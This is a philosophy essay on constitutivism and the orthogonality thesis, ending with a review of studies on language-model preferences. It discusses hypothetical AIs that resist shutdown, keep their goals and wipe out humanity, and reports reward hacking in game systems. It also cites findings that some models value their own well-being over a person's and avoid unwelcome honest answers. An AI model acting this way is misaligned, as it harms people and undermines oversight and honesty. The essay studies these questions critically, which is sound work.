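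According to Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, Ferrero later responded that the inescapability of agency shows only that nobody can challenge agency from outside, and that constitutivists may explain the authority of its norms in some other way. That seems right, but it concedes a good deal to Enoch, who was asking for an explanation of that authority. Enoch has not shown that such an explanation is impossible, but constitutivists cannot provide it just by pointing out that a standard is part of agency.

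### Martians and imperfect advisers

Leffler thinks that Ferrero's reply succeeds against the original shmagent, but he describes more sophisticated shmagents whom it does not affect. His Martians behave as Hume thought people do. They want things, form beliefs about how to get them, and move accordingly, without ever thinking about universal principles. His Saturnians have mental states that both represent the world and push them to act. Martians and Saturnians are intelligent, well informed and reflective. A Martian can weigh the pain of an operation against its benefits and explain afterwards why it went ahead.

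On Korsgaard's account, the Martians are not agents, because the categorical imperative plays no part in their psychology. Yet they seem to have reasons. A Martian could also consider whether to become an agent of Korsgaard's kind without exercising that kind of agency. Leffler concludes that constitutivism explains at most some reasons. He thinks we should prefer a theory that explains the Martians' reasons and ours in the same way.

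It would be strained for Korsgaard to compare the Martians to animals, which she thinks act on instinct and so have a different kind of agency, because we can imagine the Martians being as thoughtful as we like. Silverstein has a better answer. Enoch promised to accept whatever account of agency constitutivists gave, and anyone who says that the Martians act for reasons is disputing Korsgaard's account. This is fair, but Korsgaard then has to defend her account against a rival on which the Martians are agents.

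Evan Tiffany had already accused constitutivists of using "agency" in two senses, a minimal one when they argue that nobody can avoid being an agent and a much richer one when they derive norms from agency. Leffler rejects the charge because constitutivists can say there is only one relevant kind of agency and that it is rich. His own Martians make that answer look weak. If the Martians are agents, then following the categorical imperative is not part of agency. If they are not, then a being can deliberate, plan and get what it wants without being an agent, and it is hard to see what it is missing. The same problem arises for the being in Kant's *Religion* that has no idea of a moral law.

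Smith's version avoids this difficulty. It explains people's reasons by what their ideal counterparts would want, so it does not matter whether real people, or Martians, meet the ideal. Leffler asks why we should listen to an ideal adviser rather than a slightly imperfect one, since a knife need not be perfectly sharp to cut bread. For example, an adviser might prefer lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. These preferences are circular, but if she prefers spaghetti bolognese to all three, the circle never affects what she tells you to cook.

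This is less worrying than the Martian case. It makes no practical difference which adviser you follow if the two agree, and if they disagree because one has reasoned badly, most people would follow the other. An adviser who reasons perfectly but does not care about anyone else is a greater threat to Smith's theory. Whether such an adviser is possible depends on Smith's step from oneself to other people.

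### The problem of bad action

If Korsgaard is right that only the categorical imperative can unify an agent, it is hard to explain how anyone does wrong. If acting means following the moral law, a man who cheats his sister out of her inheritance is not acting. Similarly, a child who moves chess pieces without following the rules is not playing chess, even badly. We blame people for what they do, so if the man has not done anything, we cannot blame him. Kant has a similar problem because he says that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same.

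Korsgaard answers that unity "admits of degrees". She thinks a bad action is still an action, just as a shabby house is still a house, but it is defective because it fails to make the person who performs it a unified author of what he does. So the brother acts when he cheats his sister, but as a less than fully unified person.

This lets us blame him, but it gives an odd account of what is wrong with him. As Pauer-Studer points out, people who do terrible things often reflect carefully and plan well. The brother may have spent a year winning over the family solicitor and resisting every temptation to spend the money early. He seems to "operate as a whole", in Korsgaard's phrase, at least as well as his trusting sister does.

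Korsgaard also says that a person can govern himself by the wrong law. She takes this idea from Plato's *Republic*, which compares badly governed souls to badly governed cities. One person lives by honour, another by prudence, another by whatever he happens to want, and the tyrant by a single obsession. This describes the brother more naturally, since he may be thoroughly prudent. But Pauer-Studer objects that the idea conflicts with Korsgaard's argument for the categorical imperative. If people can govern themselves by prudence or honour, the categorical imperative is not the only law available to them, and being an agent does not commit anyone to it.

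A defender of Korsgaard could say that these other laws keep a person unified only while he is lucky. A man who lives by honour may indeed fall apart when honour requires him to do something he cannot bear, but so may a conscientious woman who has promised to be in two places at once. Caligula is less likely to do so than either of them, since he has only one aim and nothing for it to conflict with.

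### Constitutive and regulative rules

Pauer-Studer proposes a different solution. Constitutive rules define a practice, and regulative rules guide the people who take part in it. The rules of chess do both. If you move a pawn sideways once, your opponent will correct you and the game will go on, but if you keep doing it, she will conclude that you are no longer playing chess.

Pauer-Studer thinks that the categorical imperative is both a regulative and a constitutive rule of morality. As a regulative rule, it requires people to test their maxims. A man who cheats his sister while accepting that he should not has broken this rule, but he is still a moral agent, just as a chess player is still a player after one illegal move. As a constitutive rule, it defines a community whose members live by laws that all of them could accept. Caligula rejects the idea of such a community, so he may no longer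 count as a moral agent. He is still an agent, though, and we can blame him for what he does.

This distinction describes ordinary wrongdoing much better than Korsgaard's account does. But it works because Pauer-Studer makes the categorical imperative constitutive of *morality*, not of agency. She accepts that being an agent does not commit anyone to morality and says that this leaves room for serious evil. In *Kantian constitutivism and the limits of agency*, Frank (2025) similarly suggests that Korsgaard's followers speak of several capacities for rational agency, each with its own function, instead of a single one. Someone could then be bad at one and excellent at the others.

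Pauer-Studer still thinks that everyone has a reason to join the moral community. Other people's actions affect us, and without common rules we would be at their mercy. If the argument is only about safety, it will not persuade an emperor with a loyal army. She says that membership also gives people the standing of agents who respect one another. But Caligula does not want that standing and would have to give up what he most enjoys to get it. The argument will probably persuade only people who already care about mutual respect.

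### Whether a ruthless agent is less of an agent

The ideally coherent Caligula thinks about what he is doing, resists distractions and changes his plans when he learns something new. He therefore seems to be in control of himself, unlike many cruel people, who lose their tempers or cannot stop once they have started. His obsession with suffering does not seem to make him less of an agent either. A doctor who devotes her life to curing malaria may be just as single-minded, and few people would call her less of an agent for it.

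If Caligula and the doctor differ only in what they are devoted to, then anyone who calls him less of an agent than her must be judging him by his aims. If we judge agents by how well they control their impulses and carry out their plans, he is probably more of an agent than a kindly man who promises to help everybody and forgets half his promises. Korsgaard can reply that real unity requires a principle everyone could share, but that is what she set out to prove, and Caligula has no reason to grant it.

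The other two accounts, Velleman's and Smith's, do no better against him. He understands himself very well, so he achieves Velleman's aim. He also takes good care of his own ability to reason, now and in the future. On Smith's account, he lacks only the desire to help other people reason and to leave them free to do so, and that makes him a defective agent only if concern for others is already part of the ideal.

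Even if Caligula were a defective agent, he could ask why that should bother him. A very tall man may be a poor jockey and not mind. The tall man can give up racing, whereas Caligula remains an agent as long as he acts. But as Enoch pointed out, being unable to stop doing something is not a reason to do it well.

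## What follows for goal-directed artificial agents

A machine with Caligula's aims would be dangerous whether or not anyone could show it was irrational. Philosophers who write about artificial intelligence have therefore often asked the narrower question of whether being very good at achieving goals limits which goals an agent can have.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent at any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like positions on the two axes of a graph. By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, that is, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. For example, an extremely intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay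 or to make as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be unintelligent would soon lose its intelligence. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a version of the thesis that also excludes goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was.

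Bostrom states his orthogonality thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality, because some philosophers use "rational" to mean more than he needs. He mentions Parfit's example of a man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, and takes no position on whether this man is irrational. The thesis requires only that the man could still be intelligent, since he could be very skilled at scheduling his pain for Tuesdays. Parfit could therefore accept the thesis and expect a machine devoted to paperclips to outwit us, even if he considered it deeply irrational.

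An agent might need certain goals to become intelligent, even though Bostrom defines intelligence as skill in pursuing goals, whatever they are. His definition therefore doesn't settle whether the thesis is true, though it may look as if it does. Similarly, someone who hated everything about Japan might never learn Japanese, even though liking Japan isn't part of the definition of fluency.

Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire would support the thesis, because nothing that a machine learned could then change its goals by itself. Bostrom does not rely on this view. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs can motivate on their own:

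- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever those beliefs move it to do.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring any of the beliefs that motivate.
- It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

The first possibility is familiar from human life, since people often know that they ought to do one thing but want to do another more. The second is more controversial, because if there are moral truths, we might expect a very intelligent agent to discover them. Bostrom replies that an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack some faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully.

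### Whether a superintelligence would discover morality

A superintelligence is an agent that greatly exceeds human beings in nearly every intellectual task. One argument that it would be moral runs as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

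In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung attributes a similar argument to the mathematician Olle Häggström. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the first premise, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the third. Dung points out that people who accept the first premise are more likely to reject the third, so fewer may accept both than these figures suggest.

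In support of the second premise, a realist can compare moral truths with mathematical ones. A machine capable of taking over the world would surely have worked out calculus, so we might expect it to work out that suffering is bad too. One difference is that a machine that makes paperclips has a use for calculus. If it gets its sums wrong, its factories will fail, but it could wrongly conclude that suffering does not matter and still make as many paperclips. Knowing what people *believe* about right and wrong would help it predict them, but it could know this without sharing their beliefs, as a con man can. Although the machine might still discover moral truths, because reasoning skills developed for one subject may work in another, failing at its task would not reveal its moral mistakes.

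Dung concentrates on the third premise. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give excellent moral advice, but feel no inclination to follow any of it. Philosophers who accept the third premise do not usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that she is not sincerely making moral judgements, perhaps because she does not fully understand the words she uses. Similarly, a superintelligence might declare that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. The premise implies that the machine's declaration was not a sincere moral judgement, but it does not imply that the machine would refrain from killing.

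Dung's reply succeeds against the argument as stated. A realist could instead predict that understanding morality well enough will change what an agent wants, but this prediction needs evidence. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion, which draws on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. In a later summary, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Armstrong, however, lists eminent scientists whose characters ranged from humanitarian, like Darwin's, to vindictive, like Newton's.

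We can't infer much about machines from any of this, because scientists have human brains and human upbringings. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but that their brains were nearly identical compared with the whole range of possible minds.

*What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay from Oxford University Press, makes a more Kantian argument. It claims that superintelligences can reliably benefit us only if they understand from the inside what it is like to have goals that others can frustrate. They would then have to be rational agents with goals and values of their own, and if Kant is right, the values of rational agents converge. The essay suggests one way this could happen. Superintelligences will seek knowledge because it is useful whatever their goals are, and they might discover a God or a cosmic purpose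 that transforms their desires. But they might also discover that human beings do not matter, so trying to build friendly superintelligences could leave us worse off than not trying.

The essay accepts that a machine could be extremely effective without being a rational agent in this demanding sense, so it does not contradict Bostrom. The worry it raises also fits some other theories better than Kant's. If Kant was right that the moral law requires us to treat every rational being as an end, the values superintelligences converged on would protect us. Kant also allowed, in his note in *Religion*, that a being could reason superbly without any idea of a moral law.

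### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, question how the orthogonality thesis supports the claim that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. They reconstruct the usual argument in this way:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. An agent of any level of intelligence could have any goals.
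3. So superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence like ours, only greater, and in the second it means skill in pursuing a given goal. If the word has the same meaning in both, they argue, one of the premises is false. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as human beings do, while a machine that could not reflect on its goals would be no more of a threat than a chess program.

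Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about such a machine assume that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a machine that can work out that its power supply is relevant to its game could not also work out that people's suffering is relevant to what it ought to do.

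Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis does not require any such line. The thesis is about an agent's final goals and allows a superintelligence to be better than anyone at moral reasoning. The machine might think that some things are more important than Go, and it might be able to change its goal, but it would have no motive to do so if it cared only about winning at Go. Dung compares the machine to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, so changing his goal would be a bad way to achieve the one he has now.

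Müller and Cannon anticipate a reply of this kind. They accept that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but say that anyone who relies on this possibility must argue for it, because many philosophers have thought that really knowing what is right provides a motive. Dung's argument depends on the claim that only what contributes to a superintelligence's existing goals can motivate it. This claim resembles Williams's view that deliberation starts from one's existing motives, and a Kantian would reject it.

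Still, Dung's argument is stronger. Müller and Cannon need to show that reflection would lead a machine to different final goals, and their examples do not show this. They describe a general who, unlike a foot soldier, can see that it is better to lose a battle to win the war. She reconsiders the battle, but her goal is still victory. A machine could do the same by giving up a game of Go to protect its power supply. To support their conclusion, they would need an example of a general who came to doubt whether the war was worth winning, and an explanation of why any sufficiently intelligent general would do so.

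People sometimes change their final goals, the things they care about for their own sake. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This is hard to reconcile with how people come to care about a child or a cause. Dung also suggests, more plausibly, that machines may differ from us here because training can fix their goals separately from their ability to reason.

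### Four questions about arbitrary goals

Bostrom's thesis is that intelligent agents with arbitrary goals are *possible*. It does not settle whether anyone is likely to build such an agent, whether the agent would keep its goals after reflecting on them, or whether it would be fully rational.

Armstrong makes a good case that such agents are possible. For any goal that we can measure, we can describe a theoretical agent that is rewarded for achieving it and pursues that reward as well as any agent could. No real computer could run this ideal agent, but Armstrong also argues that if no efficient agent with a certain goal could exist in our world, a human society that badly wanted to build one would have to fail even with a million years and enormous resources. The society would also have to be incapable of pursuing the goal effectively itself. The point about building the agent is more convincing,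 because people who made paperclips under threat would be trying to save their lives, so their success would not show that anyone could have paperclips as a *final* goal.

Whether anyone is likely to build such an agent depends on how engineers work. Bostrom himself warns that the thesis is about logical possibility, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticizes people for moving from the claim that hostile AI is possible in theory to the claim that it is likely. Railton's suggestion matters more here than to the original thesis. If learning to reason well usually involves learning to respond to moral considerations, an amoral superintelligence might be possible but unusual.

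Dung draws some opposing evidence from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns to do whatever earns it a numerical reward. Developers can choose almost any reward, and the system will often become very good at obtaining it. Some game-playing systems have found ways to collect rewards without playing as their designers intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. But Dung recognises that it is still unclear whether *every* such reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

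Bostrom argues that most agents have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals, since they are more likely to achieve their present goals if they still have them later. He also describes exceptions. An agent might want to become more compassionate, or might simplify its goals because they take up too much memory. It might also adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to make agreements with it. Such an agent would go further than Gauthier's constrained maximiser, who need not care about honesty for its own sake. These predictions are about what an agent would do to get what it wants, so they don't settle whether it ought to want something else.

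Hume, Kant and Parfit disagree about whether the agent would be fully rational, and the orthogonality thesis is compatible with all their answers. A constitutivist might even say that a paperclip-maker is not an agent at all but something closer to Enoch's shmagent, though this would not make it any less dangerous to the people in its way.

### What language models prefer

Researchers have recently begun to measure what real AI systems prefer and how consistent those preferences are. Most of this work is on large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and then adjust to make them more useful.

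Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then looked for circular preferences like Maurice's. Random choices would produce circular preferences among three outcomes a quarter of the time, but in the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. They also assigned each outcome a numerical utility, and found that these utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models.

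What the models favoured was less reassuring. To compare the value of lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants that differ from country to country. The exchange rate between two countries comes from the numbers of lives at which their curves give the same utility. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. But larger models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force.

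These exchange rates are easy to over-interpret. The question asks a model to compare two pieces of news without making clear that one group will die if the model chooses the other, so preferring the news from Japan does not amount to choosing to let ten Americans die. The answers may also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's preferences change with the context in which it is deployed, while Mazeika and colleagues treat leftover inconsistencies as random variation.

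Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most worth choosing, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should not become less likely to choose that outcome when the outcome is improved. On average, the models met this standard in only 59.5 per cent of cases, and the best model met it in 80.1 per cent. More capable models did not do consistently better. Letting a model reason before answering usually helped, and raised the score of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent.

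The test is strict, because a model fails if its rate of choosing an outcome drops even slightly, say from 50 to 48 per cent, at any of the six steps. Most of the models' preferences did move in the right direction overall. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so the failures were not mainly due to confusion about which version was better.

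In both of these studies, models were asked what they would prefer, but nothing depended on their answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) suggests that this matters. Utilities fitted to the choices of seven models predicted their other choices with 94 per cent accuracy, but there was a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. To address this problem, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. All 20 also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

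### Coherence, good aims and the limits of the evidence

The results give little sign that more coherent models have better aims. Some highly coherent models valued human lives unequally, and the most coherent models that Wang and colleagues tested still avoided telling people unwelcome truths. This is modest evidence against the idea that an agent's aims improve automatically as its preferences become more consistent.

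These experiments do not refute Markovits, who thinks that anyone who values anything is rationally committed to valuing humanity. They mostly test whether a model's choices fit into a single ranking, and Caligula's choices also fit into one. Markovits could say that a model that ranks lives by nationality draws an arbitrary distinction, which a test for circular preferences would never detect.

Mazeika and colleagues also find that more capable models have more similar preferences. A Kantian might find this more encouraging, but the researchers suggest a simpler explanation, that developers train these models on much of the same text. The models also seem to be converging on some preferences that no Kantian would endorse.

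More generally, trained systems cannot settle what reason requires. A kind model may have picked up its kindness from human writing or from the people who trained it, so its kindness does not show that reason demands kindness. And a Kantian can say that a cruel model is not fully rational, as Kantians already say of cruel people. Wang and colleagues think that the goals of training do not easily explain many of the preferences they found, but training can produce preferences that nobody intended, just as children pick up accents that nobody set out to teach them.

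*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) compares AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. It argues that a fully autonomous agent must be able to examine and revise its own values, and that AI systems at the time could not. Even if a later model revised its values after long reflection, we would not know whether it had reasoned its way to the new ones or had learned from us which conclusions to find convincing. On Williams's view, a machine built without values to avoid this problem would have nothing to deliberate from.

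Engineers can try to give a machine moral principles without first settling whether instrumental rationality requires them. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that AI systems could follow Kant's universal-law formula even though they lack the free will and autonomy that Kant thought moral agents must have. A system would formulate a maxim for what it was about to do and check whether everyone could act on it. Sanwoolu thinks the technology behind language models could pick out the morally important features of a situation, as practical judgement does in humans.

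A machine that applied Kant's test would face the test's difficulties, including that some maxims, such as killing out of hatred, seem to pass it. Its principles would also come from its designers, just as a paperclip-maker's goal comes from whoever built it. Like Kant's merchant, it would conform to duty without acting from duty.
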